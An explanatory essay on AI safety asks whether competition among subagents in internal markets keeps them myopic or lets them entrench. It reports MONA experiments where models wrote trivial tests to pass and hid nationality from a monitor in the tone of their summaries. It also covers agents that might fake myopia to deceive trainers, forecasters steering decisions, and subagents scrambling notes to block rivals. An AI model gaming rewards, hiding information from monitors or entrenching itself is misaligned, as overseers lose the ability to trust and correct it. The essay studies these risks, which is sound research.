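# Does competition among AI subagents enforce myopia or invite entrenchment?

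## How subagents can bid for control, and what entrenchment would mean

An internal market builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system from many smaller decision-makers, called subagents, that trade with one another. Each subagent is a program or a learned policy that could decide what the whole system does next. Subagents bid for control, the right to make that decision, and their wealth rises or falls with what they earn while in control. The computer scientist John Holland began working on such systems in the 1970s. Later versions include Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s and recent designs whose subagents are language models.

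The trading is meant to solve the problem of credit assignment. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, defines this as turning feedback into improvements in strategy. In its example, a learner takes the decisive action at time 12 but sees the payoff only at time 32, with nothing to show which of its many actions earned it. An internal market assigns credit through payments between subagents. Money enters when the system earns a reward, and the subagent that collects it has already paid an earlier one for the chance to do so.

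Such a market matters for AI safety mainly because of its effect on long-term plans. A subagent that profits from distant results has a reason to work towards them, and it could secure that profit by staying in control until they arrive. Competition might remove that reason, because a rival can take control and collect the profit instead. But a subagent that is already rich might use its position to keep rivals out.

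### The parts of an internal market

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a simple auction that covers most earlier designs. At every step, each subagent observes the situation, bids for control, and proposes an action. Its bid cannot exceed its wealth, which is everything it has received minus everything it has paid. The highest bidder takes control and pays its bid to the previous holder. It then acts, keeps whatever reward the action earns, and sells control in the next auction.

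Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for collecting a parcel behind a closed door. One subagent, the opener, buys control for 5 and opens the door, which earns no reward. Another, the fetcher, buys control from the opener for 9, drives through and collects the 10. The opener has made 4 and the fetcher 1, while the subagent that brought the robot to the door has received 5. The payments have distributed the whole reward among the subagents that helped earn it, without a central system to calculate each one's share.

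New subagents enter one at a time, each with a small starting allowance, and bad ones go bankrupt. *Economy of Minds* (2026) studies this process with subagents that are language models with different prompts and fixed bids. It proves that a subagent that keeps winning in a recurring situation tends to gain wealth if it bids less than it gets back, including from resale. If it bids more, it eventually runs out of money and a newcomer replaces it. For example, a fetcher that starts with 20, bids 11 for the parcel and gets back 10 loses 1 on every win, so after ten wins it can no longer afford its bid. Over time, the surviving bids move towards what control is worth to the best available specialist. The proof assumes that payoffs stay stable. This restriction matters here because a subagent can try to make itself hard to replace by changing what its rivals would earn.

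Capping each subagent's bid at its wealth stops a reckless newcomer from buying control with money it does not have. The cap also stops a good newcomer with an allowance of 2 from outbidding an incumbent that offers 6, even if the newcomer would go on to earn 8. A holder that wins its own auction pays itself, so keeping control costs it only the sale it passed up. To address such hold-outs, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a holding charge, which takes a small fixed fraction of the holder's wealth at every step.

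The subagents in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version are fixed programs, and training changes only how much money each one has. Saying that such a subagent "wants" or "tries" to make a profit means only that its bids and actions happen to make one, and that the market therefore keeps it. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, trained each subagent's bidding by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error towards higher reward, so their subagents learn to bid for profit. Selection and learning can both produce a subagent that holds on to control, though selection can favour such a subagent only once one happens to appear.

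### What control is worth, and two ways to auction it

A sensible bid depends on what control is worth, and reinforcement learning has a standard way to express this. A state is the situation the system is in, and an action moves it to another state and may earn a reward. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

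Q-value = reward now + γ × (best Q-value available in the next state)

If γ is 0.8, collecting the parcel has a Q-value of 10, and opening the door has a Q-value of 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Suppose the robot could instead pick up a coin worth 3, after which its task ends. A system that compares immediate rewards takes the coin, but one that compares Q-values opens the door.

The best way for a subagent to turn such an estimate into a bid depends on the auction. Suppose control is worth 10, 7 and 4 to three subagents. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The first subagent gains nothing by bidding 10, so it should bid just above 7, but to do that it has to guess the other bids. If it guesses too low, it loses control to a subagent to which control is worth less.

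In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The strongest subagent can now bid its true value of 10, win, pay 7 and gain 3. Bidding 12 would not lower the price, and if a rival had bid 11, the subagent would win at a loss. Bidding 6 would give control to the subagent that values it at 7. Honest bidding is the best policy whatever the others do, so, as Chang and colleagues point out, the bidders don't have to model one another. This is useful for designers who would rather not train subagents to outwit each other.

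### Three things called myopia

People use "myopia" to describe the training, a subagent or the whole system. Much confusion about internal markets comes from mixing up these meanings.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) describes myopic training as reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, so that training judges each action by its immediate reward alone. The paper shows that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward but not its later ones. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to influence both.

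A myopic subagent gains nothing from effects beyond the current step or contract, and so does not aim at them. Myopic training is meant to produce such subagents, but it can fail. One reason is that an immediate reward may itself contain a forecast. If a supervisor scores every action by its Q-value, which estimates long-term return, a learner with a discount factor of 0 will rank the actions exactly as a far-sighted one would. Training will then favour whatever reasoning predicts those scores, including long-range planning. A subagent can also have aims that came from elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that their method prevents multi-step schemes. It only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would have supplied, and a model to which its developers have given a "character" might pursue such schemes anyway. This is a substantial worry for markets of prompted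 language models, because the models already have habits before they enter the auction.

Then there is short-sighted behaviour by the whole system, and here the internal market has its most surprising feature: myopic subagents can add up to a far-sighted system. In the design of Chang and colleagues, a subagent that wins control receives

payoff = reward now + γ × (winning bid at the next step) − price paid

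and nothing later enters its account. Now lengthen the robot's task, so that it must pick up a key before it can open the door. Competing fetchers will pay up to 10 for control in front of an open door. An opener therefore expects a discounted 8 from the sale and will pay up to 8 for a robot that holds the key. A subagent that picks up the key will, by the same reasoning, pay up to 6.4. Each of them looks no further than the next sale, yet the robot goes for the key, two steps before anything earns a reward. The bids 10, 8 and 6.4 are exactly the Q-values. Chang and colleagues proved that bidding Q-values is a Nash equilibrium of such a market, meaning that no subagent can do better by changing its own bid alone, and that a system whose subagents bid in this way chooses the best long-run actions.

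The main reason to want myopic components is to avoid plans that people cannot check. In one set-up that Farquhar and colleagues studied, a language model writes the tests for a piece of code and then writes the code. A learner rewarded for the whole sequence can write weak tests that are easy to pass, and an overseer who looks at the tests one by one sees nothing wrong. A more general hope is that a component with no stake in later rewards will have little reason to gather resources or defend a secure position, since both are mostly useful for what they bring in later.

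A myopically trained agent will not discover good strategies that its overseers cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method on the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems' risks were too limited to justify this loss. An internal market seems to avoid the loss, because the system can plan far ahead while each subagent has a short horizon. But each sale passes reward back to earlier subagents, even when the reward is for an outcome that the designers would hate. Myopic subagents could therefore assemble a harmful long plan in the same way as a plan for a delivery. Their myopia would only prevent any single subagent from having a stake in remaining in charge.

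### When a long plan pays

Whether a subagent has such a stake comes down to a small calculation. Suppose it can pay a cost c now for a gain g that arrives k steps later, and that it captures a share s of the gain. The plan pays only if

γᵏ × s × g > c

If a plan costs the subagent 3, the gain is 10, and the discount factor over the whole delay is 0.8, then a subagent that receives a share s of the gain values the plan's return at 8s. This exceeds the cost only if s is greater than 0.375. With a smaller share, the subagent does better to leave the plan alone, however good it would be for the system.

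Delay makes the test harder to pass. If γ is 0.8 per step, a gain three steps away requires a share of about 0.59, and a gain five steps away requires about 0.92. At six steps, the discounted gain is about 2.6, which is less than the cost, so no share is large enough.

The designer sets the discount factor, and the task largely fixes the cost and the gain, so competition acts on the share, s. In these terms, Demski's argument for myopia is that rivals who did not bear the cost will collect the gain and push s towards zero. A subagent can raise s in two ways.

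The subagent can sell the improved situation to the next holder. If several rivals expect a gain of 10, and control is therefore worth 8 to each of them today, their bidding drives the price close to 8. The subagent that spent 3 on the improvement then makes nearly 5 by selling. It captures almost the whole value of its plan without needing to be in control when the gain arrives, and it can remain entirely myopic because it only has to consider the next sale. This works only if buyers recognise the improvement and their payment reaches the subagent that made it. If the bids reflect less than three-eighths of the improvement's value, the investment loses money and the market will tend to eliminate it.

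The other way is to make itself hard to replace, so that it is still in control when the gain arrives. Suppose nobody will pay for the improvement, and competition from rivals leaves the subagent a one-in-five chance of being in control when the gain of 8 arrives. The plan then has an expected return of 1.6 for an outlay of 3. If the subagent scrambles its working notes so that no rival can pick up the task halfway, and this raises its chance of staying to three in five, the expected return rises to 4.8. The subagent comes out ahead as long as the scrambling costs less than 1.8, even though it does nothing for the task and may well harm it.

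A subagent is entrenched only if it keeps control by making itself harder to replace, rather than by being the best choice for the task. A subagent that wins a thousand auctions in a row because it is better than the others is not entrenched, but it may still have an incentive to interfere with its rivals. In the second-price auction above, the strongest subagent paid 7, but would have paid 4 without the runner-up. Driving that rival out would therefore save it 3 in every later auction.

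Real cases will often be mixed. A subagent might keep its notes in a private shorthand that speeds up its own work but that no one else can understand. The test is whether the shorthand would be worth the expense even if it had no effect on rivals. If the expense is 3 and the faster work is worth 4, it would be, and the trouble it causes newcomers is a side effect. If the faster work is worth only 1, the remaining 2 must come from keeping entrants out, so the shorthand is a deterrent. An observer who sees only the bids and the winners could not easily tell these two cases apart.

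## Why rivals may take the profit from a long plan

Demski's case that rivals will push an investor's share towards zero comes from a 2019 essay, *Partial Agency*. Its main example is supervised learning, in which a neural network answers a series of questions and training adjusts the network by comparing each answer with the right one. Training strengthens the patterns of connections that helped the network answer correctly and weakens those that hurt, so the patterns compete for influence much as subagents compete for wealth.

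Suppose a network forecasts traffic and drivers read its forecasts. A slightly wrong forecast in the morning could send drivers onto one road and make the evening's traffic easy to predict. This would improve the network's overall record, but training discourages it by updating the network on each forecast separately. After the morning's error, training weakens the pattern that distorted the forecast. It then strengthens whichever patterns produced the accurate evening forecast, whether or not they made the evening's traffic easy to predict.

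The distorting pattern can still gain more than it loses if it also helps produce the evening forecast. But it shares the reward with every other pattern that can give the easy answer, and those patterns, which Demski compares to parasites, were not penalized for the morning's error.

Suppose the investor loses 1 through the morning's error, and the evening's gain is 5. If ten patterns share the gain equally, the investor receives 0.5 and ends each day 0.5 worse off, while the nine free riders gain 0.5 each. The investor shrinks until it can no longer distort the forecast. With five patterns sharing the gain, the investor would break even. If only four can exploit the easy evening, it receives 1.25 and gains 0.25 overall.

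Even a profitable investor may not last. With four sharers, it makes 0.25 a day while each free rider makes 1.25, so it loses influence wherever influence depends on relative size. Demski gave Solomonoff induction as a purer example, in reply to a reader who thought the effect came from treating the questions as independent. This idealised learner does not assume independence. It weighs every hypothesis a computer could run, favouring simple ones and those that have predicted well. Each hypothesis gets full credit for its own predictions, even if another hypothesis made them easy.

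Suppose a manipulating hypothesis starts with nine times the weight of a free rider. Each morning, the manipulator assigns a probability of 0.4 to the actual outcome and the free rider assigns 0.5. Each evening, both assign 0.9. The evenings don't change the ratio of the manipulator's weight to the free rider's, but each morning multiplies it by 0.8, so the free rider is ahead after ten days. This takes only one rival, and a larger evening gain would not help the manipulator keep its lead, because the free rider would receive it too.

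Reinforcement learning is different, as Demski points out, because it tracks how much an action contributed to later rewards. The auction for control of the delivery robot does the same through resale, so the free-rider argument applies there only to benefits that nobody buys. For example, if the subagent that opens the door also oils the hinges, it speeds up every later delivery through that door, but next week's subagents pay it nothing for this if the accounts close at the end of each delivery.

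Losing such plans can be good, as when a traffic forecaster would otherwise improve its record by causing jams. Demski was interested in the effect partly because it keeps forecasts aimed at matching the world. But the same pressure also removes useful plans, such as oiling the hinges, and it does nothing to discourage harm to rivals. Demski observes that evolution favours a gene that reduces other organisms' reproduction as much as one that increases its carrier's. This usually does limited damage, because a gene has few ways to harm organisms that do not carry it, and they tend to evolve countermeasures. Harming a rival may be much easier in a market where subagents can alter one another's working conditions.

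### When the investor keeps the gain

The argument assumes that rivals can exploit what the investor has built. Demski's main exception is an inner optimiser, a part of the network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. If other patterns lack the information to use the results of its plan, they cannot share the gain. An inner optimiser that gives up 1 and is the only pattern able to collect the 5 has a net gain of 4, and training keeps strengthening it. A capable subagent could deliberately keep rivals from using its results, for instance by scrambling its working notes.

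Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose ideas about myopia had prompted the essay, made a different objection in a comment on it. He argued that a far-sighted agent can survive selection by showing "pseudo-myopic behavior", which may happen because it discounts the future enough to look myopic or because it is deceiving the people who train it. He added that far-sighted agents might be simpler than myopic ones, since pursuing a goal by every available means is a simpler rule than pursuing it by only some of them. A learning process that favours simplicity might then find far-sighted agents first.

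Demski accepted Hubinger's other points, but answered that simplicity could make manipulators common early in training and they would still lose in the end if training penalised manipulation. This answer works against a manipulator that makes sacrifices during training, but not against a subagent that bids exactly as a myopic one would until training ends or until it is rich enough to defend its position. Such a subagent makes no early sacrifice, so free riders have nothing to take from it, and it grows as fast as a genuinely myopic rival with the same skills. Demski claims that selection can favour myopia only "if the rules of the game remain intact".

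### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Free riding can remove the profit from making later questions easier, but it does not stop a forecaster from changing the outcome that decides its current score, because the sacrifice and the gain come in the same step. Even a perfectly myopic forecaster would take that gain. Researchers call this performative prediction.

The incentive comes from how people grade forecasts. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome expects its best score from reporting what it believes. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. An honest forecaster expects about −0.69 on a fair coin but −0.33 on an event with a 90% chance, so it does better when the outcome is more predictable.

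Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit where doctors give extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% would trigger the extra care and so be far too high. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90% of these patients die. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found more generally that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast usually differs from what the forecaster believes after making it.

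The doctors could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, before choosing. An honest forecaster would report 90% without the care and 20% with it. The doctors would then give the care, and the forecaster's expected score would be −0.50. But if the forecaster falsely reports 95% with the care, the doctors will withhold it. The false forecast is never tested because no patient receives the care, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.33, based on its honest forecast of 90% without the care.

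Hudson starts from a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. The proof would not cover a rule that gave higher scores for survival, but the designers of such a rule would have to specify how much they value every possible outcome. Choosing actions at random would also help, because the forecaster could no longer be sure of avoiding a test, but the doctors would then have to withhold useful care from some patients.

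### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one

score = own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others

These scores always add to zero. Suppose two forecasters both know the true risks in the intensive care unit. If both are honest, each receives 0 whichever treatment the doctors choose. Steering the doctors towards the more predictable treatment would raise both accuracy scores from −0.50 to −0.33 and leave the difference between them at 0.

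The doctors also need a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main result, they judge each treatment by the more favorable forecast. If one forecaster claims that 95% of patients will die with the extra care and the other honestly reports 20%, the doctors provide the care. The first forecaster then expects to lose 1.91, and the second expects to gain the same amount. If both make the false claim, the doctors withhold the care and both score 0, but either could have gained 1.91 by being honest. A forecaster can also persuade the doctors to withhold the care by claiming a 5% risk without it, but then expects to lose 2.38.

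Hudson proved that these two rules together make honesty an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would have taken with full information, and all the forecasts for that action are correct. Forecasters have no incentive either to lie or to be accurate about the other actions. A very large error is still risky, because a rival could make that action look attractive enough for the decision-maker to take it, then profit when the forecasts are tested.

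When two forecasters disagree, the decision-maker can average their reports if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024), the preprint of the same paper, proves that averaging still works with three or more if forecasters can form coalitions, because a group can then profit by correcting an error together. The forecasters as a whole can never raise their total score by colluding, but lying together doesn't lower it either. If they all share an aim outside the score, the only thing discouraging them from lying together is that a forecaster could score higher by defecting.

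Hudson also proved that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this general form can give the guarantee, and concluded that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not cover internal markets whose subagents earn rewards from outside the market, because those subagents can all become richer at once and their profits do not add up to zero.

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best. Training let the models learn from the effect of their forecasts on that choice, so they could learn to steer it. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all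 eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept rising, and the differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Training a model against a frozen copy of itself worked about as well as training it with a calculation that ignored how its forecasts affect the choice. The two methods are almost the same, because a model and its copy score equally whatever choice is made. Training on two slightly different forecasts from one model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced steering faster and further than ignoring the effect did. But those forecasts differed only through random noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about rivals that know different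 things.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If some don't, a forecaster who does can gain by lying. Suppose one forecaster knows the risks and the other knows nothing and always answers 50%, which scores −0.69 whatever happens. The doctors average the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the doctors provide the extra care and its expected score is 0.19. If it claims a 95% risk with the care, the average forecast is 72.5% with the care and 70% without it, so the doctors withhold the care and the informed forecaster's expected score rises to 0.37.

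The incentive to steer has returned, along with a new incentive to keep the rival ignorant. Two equally informed forecasters would each expect a score of 0, so the informed forecaster gets even its honest score of 0.19 only because its rival is ignorant. It would gain by giving up as much as that amount to deter its rival from learning the true risks.

In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes a long search for a rule that could handle private information and doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that the choice of an action reveals something about what the other forecasters reported. A forecaster should therefore report what it would believe if that action were chosen, which may differ from what it believes now. Hudson suggests avoiding the problem by using copies of one model. Each copy would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed, because a copy that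 expects the other to match its every answer also expects a score of 0 whatever it reports.

A reader of the post pointed out that a rich trader with knowledge that nobody else has can profit by steering decisions, even when traders compete for a fixed pool of money and the market is zero-sum overall. The reader proposed giving every trader a twin with the same knowledge and making each pair's earnings sum to zero.

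### Rewards for making the world surprising

Demski has also worried about the opposite kind of manipulation, in which forecasters make the world less predictable. A prediction market pays traders for improving on its current forecast. A trader can do that by learning something new, or by betting on an event the market does not expect and then causing it. More generally, a component that earns credit for corrections may gain by first creating something to correct. Demski presented this idea as speculative and expressed little confidence in the reasoning.

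When a reader asked about this problem, Hudson replied that the zero-sum rule prevents it, because making the world more random lowers every forecaster's accuracy equally and leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. This is right if all the forecasters know the same things, but the incentive that worried Demski comes from events that surprise everyone except the forecaster that caused them.

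The reader then imagined a forecaster that bribes Bob, the favourite in an election, to drop out, and predicts that Alice will win. Suppose everyone had given Bob a 90% chance, and after the bribe the forecaster gives Alice 99% while its unaware rivals keep their old forecasts. Under the ordinary logarithmic rule, the forecaster's expected score rises from −0.33 to −0.06, a gain of 0.27. Under Hudson's zero-sum rule, it rises from 0 to 2.22, because the forecaster also gains from its rivals' mistake. Hudson's rule removes the reward for surprises that affect every forecaster equally, but in this example it makes the reward for a surprise that only one forecaster foresees about eight times as large.

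Hudson agreed that forecasters with other ways to influence the world could make their own forecasts come true, but replied that a predictive model's only action, by default, is to make predictions. Subagents that bid for control of a robot can take other actions. One of them could hide the key while it controls the robot, then outbid rivals that lack information about where the key is.

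## Two experiments on whether training rewards long plans

If the free-rider argument is right, competition will gradually weaken a learner that gives up reward for benefits it cannot keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that one kind of competition has the opposite effect. They trained learners to maximize only the current step's reward and made them compete, and many of the learners began giving up immediate reward for later reward.

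Krueger and colleagues worried about systems that recommend news. Like the traffic forecaster, a recommender can improve its record without getting better at prediction, by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Training it on one click at a time should keep it from learning to do this. The researchers wanted to know which changes to the training would let it learn to do so anyway.

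### A game against one's past self

For their main test they adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that a learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it either cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did before, and its reward depends on both actions:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

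Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. But a myopic learner should defect, because defecting gives a higher reward at the current step whatever happened before. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means that something in the training has rewarded a longer view.

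Each learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The learners almost never began cooperating when they were trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning machine-learning systems in which many learners train side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the method ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. In this test, the ranking used only the reward on the last step of the interval.

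Across populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals, and large populations often ended up cooperating. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same. Each learner's own updates still pushed it towards defecting, but the copying favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had left them well placed when they were ranked, so selection restored the incentive to cooperate that the short-sighted rule had removed.

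The same thing happened in a test without a game. A predictor had to guess two random numbers that both averaged 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on that number, but made the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training led to guesses near 0, while population-based training led to guesses above 0.5.

### Why even frequent selection favoured cooperation

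Selection can obviously reward patience when learners are ranked only after many steps, but cooperation also appeared when they were ranked after every step. Krueger and colleagues explained this with an example. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the method copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the last action in the place it took over was cooperative, while the original defector earns −0.5. If the same rules continue and nothing else changes the learners, both defectors soon earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and copies of cooperators replace both defectors within a few more steps.

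A learner that cooperates now thus probably cooperated a moment ago too and is now receiving the benefit, so a one-step ranking credits cooperation with its delayed benefit.

To separate this effect from the longer time scale, Krueger and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they replaced the copying with a second layer of reinforcement learning that maximised the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the time scale is responsible. The other control had no outer layer, only a single learner with a discount factor of 0. It kept a running average of what each action had earned and usually took the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, because its averages mixed up the effect of an action with the effect of the action before it. This happened only from a contrived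 start, with one planted memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, the learner always ended up defecting. Still, the result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, even without rivals.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues used a remedy they called context swapping. Each learner acts once in its copy of the environment and then moves to the next copy, so another learner inherits the consequences.

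Suppose one learner always cooperates and another always defects. If each stays in its own environment, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the defector −0.5, so selection favours the cooperator. If they swap environments after every step, the cooperator always acts where the other has just defected and earns −1, while the defector always acts where the other has just cooperated and earns 0.5, so selection favours the defector.

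In both tests, swapping brought the long-horizon behaviour down to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The learner that kept averages never became a habitual cooperator under swapping. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in a more elaborate test, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time and ranked them by accuracy every ten steps. The recommenders under selection became accurate sooner than those that faced none, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until a single type dominated.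 At equal accuracy, the recommenders under selection caused more change than the others only above about 60% accuracy, so it seems that only fairly capable learners could exploit the chance to change their users.

Swapping had no clear effect on this drift. The method needs environments that stay interchangeable. Krueger and colleagues thought it unsuitable here because the simulated audiences become more different over time, and what works on one may not work on another.

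An internal market has both features of these experiments. It selects over long periods, because a subagent's survival depends on its accumulated wealth and not just its last reward. It also swaps subagents whenever control changes hands, since the new holder inherits whatever the old one left. An incumbent that keeps control is like a learner that stays in its own environment and collects the returns on its own investments. If it can block its replacement, it prevents the swapping that would have kept it myopic. The comparison is imperfect, because an auction can pay a departing subagent for what it leaves, which context swapping never does.

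### Enforcing myopia by rule

Farquhar and colleagues took a more direct route with the method they call MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They did not rely on rivals to take the profit from long plans. Their training rule stops later rewards from reaching earlier actions and puts an approval score in their place:

MONA maximises: reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded attempt into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward, and trained on the steps as if they were unrelated. Approval plays the same role here as the next winning bid does in the payoff from an auction for control.

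The aim was to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that work only together to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Two of the three test environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether training passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

In the first environment, the programming task, the model writes tests and then code. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Across ten runs of each method, the model trained with MONA earned less training reward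 but did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already coded too well for training to improve it, so the experiment demonstrates the incentive but does not measure how often such hacks occur in practice.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision in every case and cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. MONA reached about that level, while ordinary reinforcement learning produced near-perfect scores. Monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 under both methods.

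The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA did not change. But the monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it, probably because it already tended to avoid discussing nationality.

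The hidden message also changed during training. At first, a frozen copy of the original model could act on the summaries about as well as the trained model. Later the trained model did much better than the frozen copy, and Farquhar and colleagues concluded that it had learned to coordinate its two steps through a code that outsiders read less well. In an internal market, a code like this would protect the subagents that could read it, even if it wasn't developed to keep rivals out.

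The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and a camera ended the game as soon as it saw this. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in none and succeeded in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit. This is good evidence that the rule changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from finding the hack.

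### What the rule costs and depends on

The near-perfect result in Camera Dropbox used near-perfect advice, since the approval was computed from a program that could already do the task as intended. Without any approval, a fully myopic agent could not solve the task, because most useful moves bring no immediate reward.

Imperfect approval can also work. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the value of letting an expert take over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The overseer still has to supply the foresight that the rule removes from training. If approval is poor, designers can let the agent optimise over several steps. In Camera Dropbox, the agent did the task without hacking at some horizons even when approval was very noisy, but at longer horizons it blocked the camera. The longest safe horizon depended on how many steps the hack took, which the designers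 of a real system would not know.

The rule also doesn't help with a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. It stopped mainly because the reward included a penalty for long programs. A designer has to make the steps small enough to judge and too small to do serious harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

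The most important condition for an internal market is that approval must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as approval. The hack returned, with the agent quickly learning to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, even though it was still optimising a single step.

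Bids for control also depend on outcomes, so a subagent can profit by setting up a hack for the next subagent in control, as the summary writer did for the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues made a related point about using a prediction market as the overseer. Traders might notice nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward without anyone pointing out that the reward was undeserved, and the resulting price would encourage the hack.

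By early 2025 the core team had moved on to other work and was inviting others to test MONA on more realistic tasks. Heath's follow-up, from March 2026, still used Camera Dropbox but replaced the ideal overseer with learned ones. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

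This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to learn the harder trick of blocking the camera first. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

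### Cooperation without payment

A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post presenting MONA compared its agent at successive steps to generations that each look after themselves. One generation might exploit the next or try to restrict its choices, but generations might also cooperate. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger describe how they could cooperate without compensating each other.

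In the example, an agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next. An agent that cares only about its own episode seems certain to press the button, because doing so adds 1 point whatever the previous agent did. But if every agent presses it, each one after the first gets −9, when each would have gotten 0 if none had.

Now suppose each agent knows that its predecessor reasoned as it does. An agent cannot change what its predecessor did, but it may still treat its own decision to refrain as evidence that its predecessor refrained too. If the two choices match with probability p, the expected value is 1 − 10p for pressing and −10(1 − p) for refraining. Refraining looks better once p is above 0.55, so a fairly weak resemblance is enough. Xu and Hubinger call this superrationality. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, the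 learner that kept averages showed a crude form of the same pattern without any reasoning.

Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. If pressing the button after step 1,000 instead takes 10 points from every agent, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step has passed won't press it, purely for its own immediate benefit.

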